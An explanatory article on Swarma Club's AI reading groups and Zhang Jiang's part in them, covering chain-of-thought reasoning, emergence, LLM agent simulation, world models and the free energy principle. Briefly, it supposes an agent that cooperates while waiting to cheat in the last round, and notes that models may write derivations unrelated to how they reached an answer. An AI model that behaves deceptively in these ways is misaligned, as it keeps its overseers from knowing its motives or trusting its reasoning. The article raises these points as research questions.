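# Swarma Club's reading groups on large models, AGI and AI safety, and Zhang Jiang's part in them

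## What are the Swarma reading groups, and which did Zhang Jiang start?

Swarma Club (集智俱乐部) is a Chinese community for people who study artificial intelligence and complex systems, such as ant colonies, brains and markets, whose behaviour arises from the interactions of their many parts. Zhang Jiang (张江), now a professor at the School of Systems Science of Beijing Normal University, founded it in 2003. Since 2008 the club has run reading groups (读书会), which are series of weekly sessions where researchers take an audience through the papers on one theme. Since March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, several of these groups have covered large AI models and what might come after them.

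Each reading group has its own initiators (发起人), the researchers the club credits on the group's launch page with starting it. Zhang Jiang is an initiator of four of the eight AI-related groups listed below. Other people started the remaining four, and the initiators of two of those include members of his research group.

### The founder and his organisations

The fullest recent description of how Swarma Club is organised is on the launch page for its group on simulating societies with AI agents (集智俱乐部, 2025; the club publishes under its Chinese name). The page's biography of Zhang Jiang describes him as founder of Swarma Club and Swarma Campus (集智学园), chair of the Swarma Research Center (集智科学研究中心), and a former adviser to research institutes at Tencent and Huawei. The Research Center, a private non-profit, operates the club. Swarma Campus, a start-up that grew out of the club in 2016 to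 spread knowledge of complexity science and AI, co-organises the reading groups. Every group is therefore run through organisations he founded, regardless of who proposed it.

His stated research fields are causal emergence, the modelling of complex systems, and scaling theory, the study of how a system's properties change with its size. Causal emergence occurs when a coarse description of a system has stronger causal links, by a stated measure, than the detailed description. The topic seems to have moved up his list while the club was reading about it. The notice for the club's first group on causal emergence, which began in August 2021, lists his fields as complex networks and machine learning, complex systems, and computational social science (集智俱乐部, *因果涌现读书会启动*). By September 2024, when the club launched a group on a theory of consciousness, it had held five seasons on causal emergence,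 and the topic was listed first among his interests (集智俱乐部, 2024).

### Emergence, language models, AGI and alignment

A system shows emergence when it has patterns or abilities that its parts do not show on their own. In its 2021 notice, 集智俱乐部 set a stricter condition, that the large-scale property cannot be reduced to the small-scale ones. Its example was an insect, which goes where it wants even though its molecules only collide and react. AI researchers often use the word more loosely, for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack. The researcher Jason Wei used it that way in a talk at the club's annual conference, and 集智俱乐部 (2024) scheduled a replay of the talk for a later reading group on language models.

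A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system able to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones, but there is no settled definition beyond that. *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (Mitchell and 徐, 2024) pairs an essay by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and Portland State University, with a reply by her translator Xu Bowen (徐博文), a co-founder of the club's AGI group. Mitchell points out that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind defines AGI by the range of human cognitive tasks it can do, while OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work, and she asks whether the concept is coherent. Xu grants that AGI still lacks a rigorous definition,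 but he holds that "general" has had a plain enough meaning from the start: the system is not built for one domain. He also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language survey from Peking University, also includes human values in its definition.

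### How a group runs

The 2025 group on agents is a fair example of the format. Its launch page gives the background to the field, five core questions, a framework of themes, introductions to the four initiators, and a long reading list. The list includes textbook introductions, papers on how to validate a simulation, and applications in finance, management, military studies and psychology. A copy is on Pattern (集智斑图), the club's site for papers, where members can save what they want to read. The group met online on Tuesdays from 7:30 to 9:30 p.m., and the club expected the meetings to continue for about eight weeks.

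To join, a newcomer scans a code in the messaging app WeChat, fills in a form, pays, and contacts a member of staff, who adds them to the group's chat. The paid place covers live questions to the speakers, recordings, shared materials and the chat. After the AGI group finished, the club continued to sell places that gave access to its recordings and chat.

Initiators usually give talks as well as organise the group. At the opening of a 2024 group called AI by Complexity, five of the six initiators and a guest from Fudan University each spoke for about half an hour, in an evening that Swarma Club planned to last more than three hours. The group had just over 100 members at that point. Any member may apply to give a talk while a group is running, and those who become speakers get their fee back.

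Members who earn enough points get a refund on the fee. They earn points by correcting subtitles, writing up sessions, summarising new papers, drafting articles for the club's WeChat account, or editing entries in its online encyclopedia (集智百科). The same arrangement applies to initiators and speakers, who, according to the club, receive no other payment.

The terms have shifted over the years. In 2021 the price was an explicit deposit of 299 yuan, and 集智俱乐部 returned it in full to anyone who met one of three conditions:

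- giving a talk of about an hour, after a trial run;
- publishing a set of illustrated reading notes of at least 3,000 characters on the club's account;
- earning 299 points for encyclopedia work.

The club offered an extra reward to members who drafted a research paper inspired by the group within two months of the group's end, if the paper later appeared in a recognised journal and thanked the club. A product plan that passed the club's review could earn the same reward. By September 2024 the refund section of the launch page addressed students in particular, but the 2025 terms again refer to members in general.

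People must pay to access the live sessions and recordings, but the refund encourages members to write about them in Chinese, and the club publishes some of this writing openly, so anyone can read some of what the groups taught. For example, the first session of the AI + Science group in 2023 was turned into a long illustrated article by Wu Tailin (吴), who gave the talk, and Tao Ruyi (陶), who wrote it up. It is unknown whether Tao did this for a refund, but members earn points for this kind of work.

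The club does not allow "empty" philosophical and speculative talk that strays from the group's theme and from scientific questions about complexity. Staff first warn an offender, then remove them from the chat and refund the part of the series they have not attended. The club says the rule is meant to keep discussion professional and focused. It seems to exclude opinion with no literature behind it, rather than all philosophy. The same rule appears on the launch page of the 2024 consciousness group, where 集智俱乐部 asks what consciousness is and whether a large AI model could have it. That group approached the question through a theory with a numerical measure and a list of papers.

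### The club's account of its record

On its 2025 launch page, the club (集智俱乐部) says its reading groups have covered more than 50 themes since 2008, including complex systems, AI, the brain and consciousness, the life sciences and causal science. It counted more than 40 on an older launch page for a group on causal science. The club traces the weather app Caiyun (彩云天气) to a 2013 group on deep learning, and a crowdsourced book, *走近2050* ("Approaching 2050"), to a 2015 group on flows of collective attention. It says the causal science groups, which began in 2020, grew into China's largest community for that field.

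All this comes from the club's description of itself, which it reprints with small changes across its launch pages. The club can count its themes reliably, but its claims about origins are harder to assess because it doesn't explain how the deep learning group led to the app. It also gives no membership figures to support "largest" and names none of the research papers it says came out of collaborations in the groups.

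### Who started the AI groups

The table lists eight groups since 2023 whose start dates and initiators are confirmed by club notices. The club may well have run other AI groups in this period, and more since July 2025, when the latest group in the table began.

| Group | Start | Initiators | Zhang Jiang's stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 后ChatGPT读书会 (Post-ChatGPT) | 3 March 2023 | Zhang Jiang, Xiao Da, Li Yanran, Cui Peng, Hou Yueyuan, Zhong Hanting, Lu Yi | Initiator, named first |
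| AI+Science读书会 | 26 March 2023 | Wu Tailin, Hu Hongye, Liu Ziming | None stated |
| AGI通用人工智能读书会 (AGI) | 21 September 2023 | Yue Yutao, Shen Macheng, Xu Bowen | None stated |
| 自由能原理与强化学习读书会 (Free energy principle and reinforcement learning) | 10 March 2024 | Mu Muyun, He Zhen, Zhang Dexiang | Not an initiator; Mu belongs to his research group |
| AI by Complexity读书会 | June 2024 (announced for the 10th, opening session set for the 17th) | You Yizhuang, Liu Yu, Zhang Zhang, Mu Muyun, Yang Mingzhe, Tian Yang | Not an initiator; Mu and Yang belong to his research group |
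| 整合信息论读书会 (Integrated information theory; includes machine consciousness) | 28 September 2024 | Zhang Jiang, with He Jing, Lyu Aobo, Tian Yang, Yue Yutao, Zhang Yanbo, Yuan Bing, Wang Zhipeng | Lead initiator |
| 大模型2.0读书会 (Large language models 2.0) | 7 December 2024 | Zhang Jiang, Feng Xidong, Wang Weixun, Zhang Jie | Initiator, named first |
| 大模型时代下的Agent建模与仿真读书会 (Agent modelling and simulation in the age of large models) | 8 July 2025 | Gao Dehua, Xue Xiao, Zhang Jiang, Zeng Li | Co-initiator, named third |

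Zhang Jiang always appears alongside other initiators. He and six others started the Post-ChatGPT group to go through the technology behind ChatGPT and look for its weak points. The club advertised this group at the end of the article by 吴 and 陶. He started the 2024 language-model group with a research scientist at Google DeepMind, a reinforcement learning researcher at Alibaba, and a doctoral student at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He started the agent group with three people from a business university in Shandong, Tianjin University and the National University of Defense Technology.

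A list of initiators does not show who chose the papers or did most of the planning. The consciousness group is the exception, because its reading list credits a recommender for most of its six parts. It credits Zhang Jiang with four, two of them jointly with colleagues: the survey articles, the methods for approximating the theory's measure, the tests in neuroscience, and the extensions to other complex systems. It credits Yue Yutao with the part on machine consciousness, which is the closest to AI.

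Yue had earlier started the AGI group with Shen Macheng and Xu Bowen. In that group's notices, 集智俱乐部 (2023) describes Yue as head of a research institute for perception technology, Shen as having a doctorate from MIT, and Xu as a doctoral student at Temple University. The AI + Science group also came from outside Zhang Jiang's circle, according to its notices, which list initiators at Stanford, Harvard and MIT. Zhang's organisations hosted both groups, but it would be a mistake to credit him with starting either.

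He is more closely connected to the two groups from the first half of 2024. 集智俱乐部 describes Mu Muyun, who helped to start the free energy group, as a doctoral student in Zhang Jiang's research team on causal emergence. A few months later, Mu and Yang Mingzhe, a master's student from the same team, were initiators of AI by Complexity. 集智俱乐部 also lists Mu among the seven initiators of the second season of a related group, on building models of complex systems automatically from data. Zhang Jiang is not one of the seven. His students were evidently organising groups under their own names, and how much he advised them is not on record.

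## What did the groups teach about language models and AI agents?

It is unclear what the Post-ChatGPT group of 2023 covered from week to week. The Large Language Models 2.0 group, which began in December 2024, studied how models can reach answers through reasoning. The 2025 group on agents studied what happens when many models interact in a simulated society.

### Reasoning in steps

The occasion for the 2024 group was o1, a model that OpenAI had released that September and that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training. 集智俱乐部 described o1 as a new paradigm that joins learning with reasoning, and wanted the group to explore how OpenAI might have built it. The group had five themes:

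- how reasoning in large models has developed;
- better reasoning through search, including Monte Carlo tree search;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results;
- chain of thought, and how to build it into the model;
- self-improvement and the checking of reasoning.

Zhang Jie, one of the initiators, gave the second session with Chu Zheng, a doctoral student at Harbin Institute of Technology. Zhang Jie works on the safety and alignment of large models, and Chu is the first author of a survey of chain-of-thought research. It is unclear who spoke at the other sessions or whether Zhang Jiang gave a talk.

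Chain of thought means having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Slides on large models from Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (Tsinghua KEG, 2023) used a standard example. Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans, each holding three. How many does he have now? A model using chain of thought first writes that two cans of three make 6, then that 5 + 6 = 11, instead of answering "11" straight away.

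The extra writing helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so every written step adds more computation. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so the 6 is already in the text when it has to add.

Wei and his co-authors introduced the method in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the first paper on the session's reference list. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, without retraining the model, and the model copied the format when it answered a new question. This raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems from about 18% to 57% for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

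Swarma Club also listed a mathematical explanation by Feng Guhao and colleagues (2023), who studied transformers, the network design behind most language models. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot directly answer certain arithmetic and equation problems unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes out the steps. The proof shows that such a transformer exists, but not that ordinary training will find it.

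In a single chain, one bad step can spoil everything after it. One remedy on the reading list is to generate several chains for the same question and take the most common answer. Tree of Thoughts goes further and lets the model compare partial solutions. For example, the task might be to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each once. A model might try 9 + 13 = 22, which leaves 4, 10 and 22, and these cannot make 24. In a tree, the model (or a separate program) judges that branch unpromising, goes back, and tries 13 − 9 = 4 instead. That leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Tree of Thoughts*, found that GPT-4 solved 4% of such puzzles with an ordinary chain and 74% with a tree.

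Graph of Thoughts lets branches rejoin, which a tree does not, so a model can sort two halves of a long list separately and then merge the results. The session's outline included several more variants, among them Program-of-Thought, in which the model writes a short program and a computer runs it to do the arithmetic. Branching and merging take extra computation, which would be wasted on a simple problem like the one about Roger's tennis balls.

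### Training the reasoning in

So far the reasoning depends on a prompt or an outside program. The speakers ended by asking how to internalise it, which can mean two different things. A developer can train a model to produce long chains of reasoning by default, as o1 does, or to answer without writing out the steps.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), whose paper Swarma Club listed for the session, tried the latter. They started with a model that wrote out every step, deleted the earliest steps from its training examples, trained it again, and repeated this until only the answer remained. A version of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. Ordinary training failed beyond four digits. Hao and colleagues, in a paper from the same month as the session, kept the intermediate steps but stopped turning them into words.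 Their model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input.

The drawback is that people can no longer read the steps, although how much written steps reveal is debatable. A model can reach an answer one way and then write a plausible derivation that had little to do with it. The outline put "explainable" in quotation marks when describing chain of thought, and two of the listed papers are about making chains faithful, meaning that the steps actually produce the answer. In one of them, by Lyu and colleagues (2023), the model translates the question into a formal program, which a separate solver runs. The answer has to follow from the program, but the model may still have mistranslated the question.

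Search can also supply training data, which connects the group's second theme with its third. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method inspired by AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The search looks ahead from each step of a solution to find which continuations tend to end well. This turns a single judgement of the final answer into a judgement of every step, and the model trains on pairs of better and worse steps. The process is then repeated with the improved model.

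Many people trying to reproduce o1 in late 2024 thought tree search might be the key method. In January 2025, about when the group was due to finish, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had successfully trained with a simpler method, mainly reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) also reported that the company had tried Monte Carlo tree search and run into trouble when scaling it up. The group's syllabus included reinforcement learning too, but its emphasis on search reflects what people were guessing at the time.

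Answers are easiest to check when a question has a clear right answer. In 2025, Chan, Xu and colleagues noted in *Boosting Policy and Process Reward Models with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that researchers had mostly tested the o1 approach on coding and mathematics. They set out to extend it to open-ended questions.

### Do abilities emerge with scale?

The second session opened with a recording of Wei's talk on emergent abilities, and chain of thought was one of his main examples. In the 2022 experiments, it did not help small models and began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. AI researchers call this emergence, in a looser sense of the word, and usually also claim that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the small models' results.

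In *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei asked whether anything other than scale could unlock emergent abilities. He also asked whether behaviours that exist only in future models might pose new risks. The session on o1 in effect addressed his first question, since o1 improves its answers by computing for longer.

The idea of emergent abilities had reached Chinese readers before any of these groups met. 符, Khot and 彭 (2022) finished the Chinese version of a long article about it in December 2022, three months before the Post-ChatGPT group opened. They translated "emergent" as 突现, while Swarma uses 涌现, and they counted complex reasoning and robustness to unfamiliar data among these abilities. They also wanted clear reasons for switching to large models, which were expensive and hard to use.

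Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave the best-known reply in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is p⁵. If p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

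When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, the sharp jumps largely became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, each harsh or discontinuous. Their result weakens the inference from a sudden jump in a score to a sudden change inside the model, but they did not claim that real emergence is impossible. All-or-nothing marking is also sometimes appropriate, because a bank transfer with one wrong digit is still wrong.

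The club seems to have given this objection little attention. In a review of language-model research in 2023, published by 集智俱乐部, Guo Ruidong (郭瑞东) wrote that models show entirely new abilities as they grow, and did not mention the dispute, although Schaeffer's paper had appeared that April. The paper is also not among the main references for the 2024 session. Someone may still have raised the objection in discussion.

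Part of the confusion arises because "emergence" has two meanings. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a think tank at Georgetown University, separates the complex-systems meaning from the newer one. All deep learning involves emergence in the complex-systems sense, because nobody can easily predict what a network will do from its millions or billions of parameters. The scoring objection doesn't apply to this kind of emergence.

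Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a more demanding standard. They look for higher-level properties that let a scientist replace a description of many parts with a few variables. With temperature and pressure, for example, a scientist can describe a gas without tracking each molecule. A rising test score does not meet that standard unless someone also finds the simpler variables. They also treat intelligence as solving problems faster and with fewer resources. Models that improve by using more parameters, or more computation per answer, do not obviously qualify.

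Finding such variables would take a different kind of research from building more tests. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) makes this point about benchmarks, which researchers keep adding even though they still haven't explained the behaviours behind the scores.

### From fixed rules to language-model agents

Emergence was also the attraction of the 2025 group, this time among many agents instead of inside one network. In agent-based modelling, a researcher gives rules to many simulated individuals and watches what their interactions produce. 集智俱乐部 set the group five core questions:

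1. What is agent-based modelling, and how have its main techniques changed?
2. What could it contribute to complex systems theory in the age of large models?
3. How do large models let agents think for themselves and adapt?
4. What new social phenomena will emerge when such agents interact?
5. How will it change research in finance, psychology, management and military studies?

The fourth question presupposes that there will be new phenomena, which is one of the things a simulation would need to show. The club was generally enthusiastic. It expected agents to reason, remember, negotiate in ordinary language and have personalities, and it hoped to use them to build "high-fidelity" simulators of society.

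Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, one of the classics in the launch page's introduction, illustrates well what changes. Schelling first worked it out with coins on paper and published it around 1970, though the club placed it among work of the 1980s and 1990s.

In a common version of Schelling's segregation model, agents of two colours live on a grid with some empty squares. Each agent moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours share its colour. An agent with eight neighbours therefore moves if two of them share its colour (25%) and stays if three do (37.5%). The program repeats this until no agent moves. At the start, about half of an agent's neighbours share its colour. By the end, around 70% typically do, although 30% would be enough for every agent to stay. A researcher can show how this segregation arises by changing the 30% threshold and running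 the model again.

With language-model agents, the researcher gives each agent a description, such as a 34-year-old nurse with two children and a modest rent, and a memory of past events instead of writing the rule. The program then describes the neighbourhood in words and prompts the agent to decide whether to move. The reply might mention the school or a friendly conversation with the people next door, neither of which exists in Schelling's model. Agents can also talk and persuade each other to stay.

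This is richer but much harder to interpret, because there is no 30% threshold to adjust. If the city segregates, the cause could be the agents' circumstances, the wording of the prompt, or something the language model learned in training, which quite possibly included descriptions of Schelling's result. A new version of the language model might also produce a different outcome.

In an intermediate case from the reading list, Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales (2020) gave Schelling-like agents rewards and let them learn where to move by reinforcement learning. Segregation fell when the researchers also rewarded contact between the two groups. The agents find their own behaviour, but the researcher still sets the rewards and can vary them.

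Reinforcement learning is one of the largest themes on Swarma Club's list. It includes DeepMind's game-playing agents, a simulated economy for designing taxes, and language models that carry out research. Other themes cover social networks, causal inference, and "computational experiments", the speciality of Xue Xiao, who is one of the initiators and an author of eight of the listed works. The part on language models includes a simulated economy called EconAgent, a study of echo chambers, and a few papers from 2018 and 2019 that are unrelated to language models in the current sense of the term.

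### How would anyone know the simulation is right?

Researchers who build simulations usually check separately whether the program does what its designer meant (verification) and whether the model matches the part of the world it is supposed to represent (validation). The reading list has eleven entries on these checks, but they were written with conventional models in mind. A researcher can verify Schelling's model by reading its code, but nobody can look up a language model's decision rule, which is somewhere in its billions of parameters.

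Validation also becomes harder. In the 2023 review for 集智俱乐部, Guo relayed a warning from a study of networks among language-model agents that each agent must respond believably and the agents together must reproduce the full range of human behaviour. If 60% of people in a neighbourhood would stay and 40% would leave, a model that always answers "stay" gives the more likely answer each time but simulates a neighbourhood that nobody leaves.

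There is evidence that this happens. Guo described an experiment in which GPT made budget decisions about risk, time, social preferences and food. Its choices were more economically rational than those of human subjects, but its preferences varied less. Another study in the same review tested models on three simple games and found that GPT-4 was much worse than human players at strategic reasoning. A researcher could not correct for both differences with a single adjustment, because the models were more rational than people in one setting and less rational in the other.

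The strongest warning on Swarma Club's 2025 list is a paper in the psychology section, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025). It compared four language models with people from 16 demographic groups, in studies with 3,200 participants. A model asked to answer as a member of a group tended to answer as outsiders imagine the group, and its answers varied less than those of real members. The paper traces both problems to how developers train the models. Text from the internet rarely records who wrote it, and training favours likely answers over the full range. A simulated city of such agents would have too little disagreement within each group, and that disagreement helps determine who moves and who stays.

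The military section of Guo's review for 集智俱乐部 covered WarAgent, which uses language-model agents as countries to replay the two world wars and China's Warring States period. Its designers wanted to see which triggers and conditions lead to war, and perhaps to help prevent future wars. But a language model's training data includes a great deal about 1914, so if the simulated Europe goes to war, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the agents' situation rather than the training data.

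Games with adjustable rules are easier to control. Huang and colleagues (2025), also on the military list, ran language models through eight classic games in a framework called GAMA-Bench. In one, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all choose 0. The researchers could change the fraction to make a version that was less likely to be in the model's training data. Of the 13 models they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest, with 69.8 out of 100. Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may well do better. For social simulation, though, a model with a better score could be less realistic, because people playing this game for the first time mostly choose numbers well above 0.

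Swarma Club gave AI safety as one reason for the group. By watching agents cooperate, compete, learn and correct themselves, members might come to understand large models better, find ways to explain their strategies and motives, and so guard against safety and ethical risks that could be irreversible. This is a sensible aim, since agents may behave differently together than they do alone, and simulation is a relatively easy way to check.

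Still, none of the five core questions is about safety, and the reading list has no separate section on it. The club also didn't say how researchers could explain agents' motives by watching them. An agent that cooperates for twenty rounds might value cooperation or might be waiting to cheat in the last round, and its behaviour during those twenty rounds would look the same either way. Researchers could vary the length of the game, or hide it from the agent, and see what changes. Even then, they would be inferring a motive from behaviour in a simulated world that may not match the real one well.

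## How did the groups connect AI with world models, complexity and science?

The 2025 group on agents put AI agents into simulated worlds. The spring 2024 group on the free energy principle and reinforcement learning studied world models. A world model is an agent's internal simulation of how its surroundings change, which it uses to predict the results of its actions. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

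### Are Sora and language models world models?

In February 2024 OpenAI presented Sora, which generates video from text, as a step towards simulating the world. At its first session, that March, the group asked whether Sora was a world model and whether language models could lead to AGI. In its notice, Swarma Club reported the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that a model which predicts the next token is a simplified special case of a world model. On this view, such a model lacks a variable for the agent's action and a hidden representation of the state of the world.

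In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard the same month, LeCun (2024) described an agent that plans with a world model. It predicts the state that a sequence of actions would lead to, and searches for the sequence that best meets its goal within fixed safety constraints. It plans at several levels. To get from an office in New York to Paris, for example, the agent first works out that it must reach the airport, then that it needs a taxi, then that it must go down to the street.

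LeCun objects to Sora because a video generator has to produce every pixel, including the movement of each leaf beside a road, which nobody can predict and no driver needs to know. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes him calling this way of modelling the world "wasteful and doomed to failure". His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the present scene and the future scene into lists of numbers and predicts the second list from the first. A network that turned every scene into the same list would make perfect but useless predictions, so training has to reward lists that keep information about the scene.

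In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) agrees that language models are a special case of world models, but argues that researchers can move from token prediction to JEPA gradually by changing what the model predicts. In a language model, the state is the text so far, and the only action is to choose a token, which is then added to the text. This alone proves little, because it describes how the text changes, not the world the text is about. Stronger evidence comes from a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy, so the model had apparently built the kind of hidden state that LeCun thought language models lacked.

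Quanta Magazine is more sceptical, even about Othello, and describes what models learn as "bags of heuristics", or disconnected rules of thumb. One model gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when researchers from Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets. With a consistent map, it could have found a way round. The two experiments test different things, because a model can hold accurate information about its world and still fail to use it when something changes. Both used models trained for one narrow task, so they don't show what a large general model learns.

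Some of LeCun's other criticisms are now outdated. In the Harvard slides, he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were bad at, and noted that they do a constant amount of computation between input and output. Models that write out long chains of reasoning get around that limit and have since become very good at mathematics.

Researchers still disagree about whether video generators qualify as world models. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics research, includes them but warns that most predict only what a camera would see and may model cause and effect only to a limited extent. A broader survey, *World Models* (2026), also treats the question as open. It describes Pandora, a video generator that accepts written instructions as actions, which supply the action variable in LeCun's definition. Sora, as OpenAI first presented it, made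 a whole clip from one description, so it was further from a model that an agent could use for planning.

### Surprise and free energy

The group hoped to find one principle behind both perception and action. Its candidate was the free energy principle, proposed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who gave the group a talk. The principle holds that living things perceive and act to minimise surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation, −ln p(o). An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 has a surprise of 4.6.

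Calculating surprise directly is often impractical, because the agent would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. It can instead minimise a quantity that is never smaller than surprise, the variational free energy:

F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

- o is what the agent observes, and s is the hidden state of the world behind it.
- q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state.
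- p(s|o) is the belief it ought to hold after the observation, according to its own model and Bayes' rule.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first belief is from the second. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.
- −ln p(o) is the surprise.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it rained overnight. The pavement is wet after 80% of rainy nights and, because of street cleaning, after 20% of dry ones. The probability of a wet pavement is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so seeing a wet pavement has a surprise of 1.14. Half of the 0.32 comes from rainy nights, so the person should now believe there is a 50% chance that it rained. If they keep the probability at 20%, the KL term is 0.19 and the free energy is 1.33. Raising it to 50% reduces the free energy to 1.14.

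*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes free energy in another form, as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from where it started, and accuracy is how well it accounts for the observation. In the example, moving from 20% to 50% adds 0.22 of complexity but improves accuracy by 0.42, so the free energy falls by about 0.19 after rounding. An agent can use this form without first knowing the correct belief.

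Perception alone cannot bring the free energy below 1.14. To reduce the surprise itself, the agent has to learn a better model or act to change what it observes. 集智俱乐部 described perception as changing beliefs to fit the world, and action as changing the world to fit beliefs.

### From free energy to reinforcement learning

On 12 May 2024 Mu Muyun, one of the initiators, connected these ideas to reinforcement learning. According to 集智俱乐部, Mu matched minimising variational free energy to learning a world model, because both balance accurate prediction against complexity.

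The session's reading list includes Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from images, which shows how close this match is. Dreamer compresses what it has seen into a small hidden state and predicts the next state. Its training rewards it for reconstructing the image, which corresponds to accuracy, and penalises a gap between the state it predicted and the one it infers after seeing the new image, which corresponds to complexity. Dreamer then practises its behaviour in sequences generated by its learned model. Mu also covered models with several levels, which an agent may need in a complicated environment, as in LeCun's example of a trip to Paris.

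To choose an action, an agent has to consider observations it has not yet made, so it uses expected free energy instead. In the version given by Mazzaglia and colleagues, expected free energy is low when an action is expected to bring useful information or lead to observations the agent prefers. Mu linked seeking information to exploration, and seeking preferred observations to exploitation, which means using what the agent already knows to get what it wants.

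For example, a delivery robot might know one route so well that it has nothing left to learn there. Its preference score for the likely result is −0.5, so the route's expected free energy is 0.5. A new corridor is equally likely to be open or blocked, and trying it would show which, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. If the average preference score for the corridor is −1.0, its expected free energy is 1.0 − 0.69 = 0.31. The robot tries the corridor because this is lower. After that it has nothing more to learn about either route, so it chooses by preference alone.

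Real agents can rarely calculate the value of information exactly. One method on Mu's reading list trains several predictive models and sends the agent to places where their predictions disagree.

The match is looser for preferences. In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward, whereas in active inference, the theory of action based on the free energy principle, the preferences belong to the agent, as a probability distribution over what it expects to observe. An agent that likes warmth in effect predicts that it will be warm. The designer has to choose this distribution, and with enough freedom in the choice, almost any behaviour will count as minimising expected free energy. It is therefore easier to test a particular agent built on the principle than the principle itself. In an earlier session, Zhang Zhengquan, a doctoral student at Fudan University, compared active inference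 agents with agents that use model-based reinforcement learning.

LeCun's criticism of Sora applies here too. The accuracy term requires a model that predicts observations, which Dreamer does by reconstructing images. LeCun recommended abandoning generative models of this kind, although the Harvard lecture also used variational free energy to limit how much information a hidden variable carries.

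### How good is a complex system?

The AI by Complexity reading group, which began in June 2024, covered the free energy principle along with several other theories. The organisers wanted to know how to measure the quality of a complex system, how such systems work, and whether the answers could help people design better AI. Swarma Club planned six talks for the first session.

| Speaker | Subject |
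|---|---|
| Zhang Zhang | Complex networks in machine learning, and large models as complex systems |
| Yu Yuguo | How limited energy shaped the brain, with lessons for low-power AI |
| Tian Yang | Dynamical systems theory and neural networks for scientific computing |
| Mu Muyun | The free energy principle and reinforcement learning |
| Liu Yu | Compression, intelligence and algorithmic information theory |
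| Yang Mingzhe | Causal emergence and critical states in neural networks |

Liu's talk was about the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. In this theory, an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but a program that prints a million random digits has to be nearly as long as the digits themselves. No general method can find the shortest program, but ordinary compression software can estimate its length. The software can also measure how similar two files are. If they compress to 100 kilobytes each and 110 together, they share most of their content, whereas a combined size near 200 means they share almost nothing.

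Compression is directly linked to language models and to surprise. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, an efficient code can store that token in about three bits, which is its surprise in base-2 logarithms. A model that predicts text better therefore compresses it better.

A different criterion in Yang's talk was how close a network is to a critical point. A signal soon dies out if each active unit sets off fewer than one other on average, while activity floods the network if each sets off many more than one. Near the critical point, a signal can last a long time without flooding the network, which may help the network predict long sequences.

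These criteria can give conflicting results. A large language model compresses text extremely well but uses far more power than a brain, so it would do well by Liu's measure and badly by Yu's. Going by their titles, none of the first seven sessions compared the measures. The fifth came nearest to the group's aim, with a talk by Jiang Chunheng on how a network's properties determine a neural model's performance.

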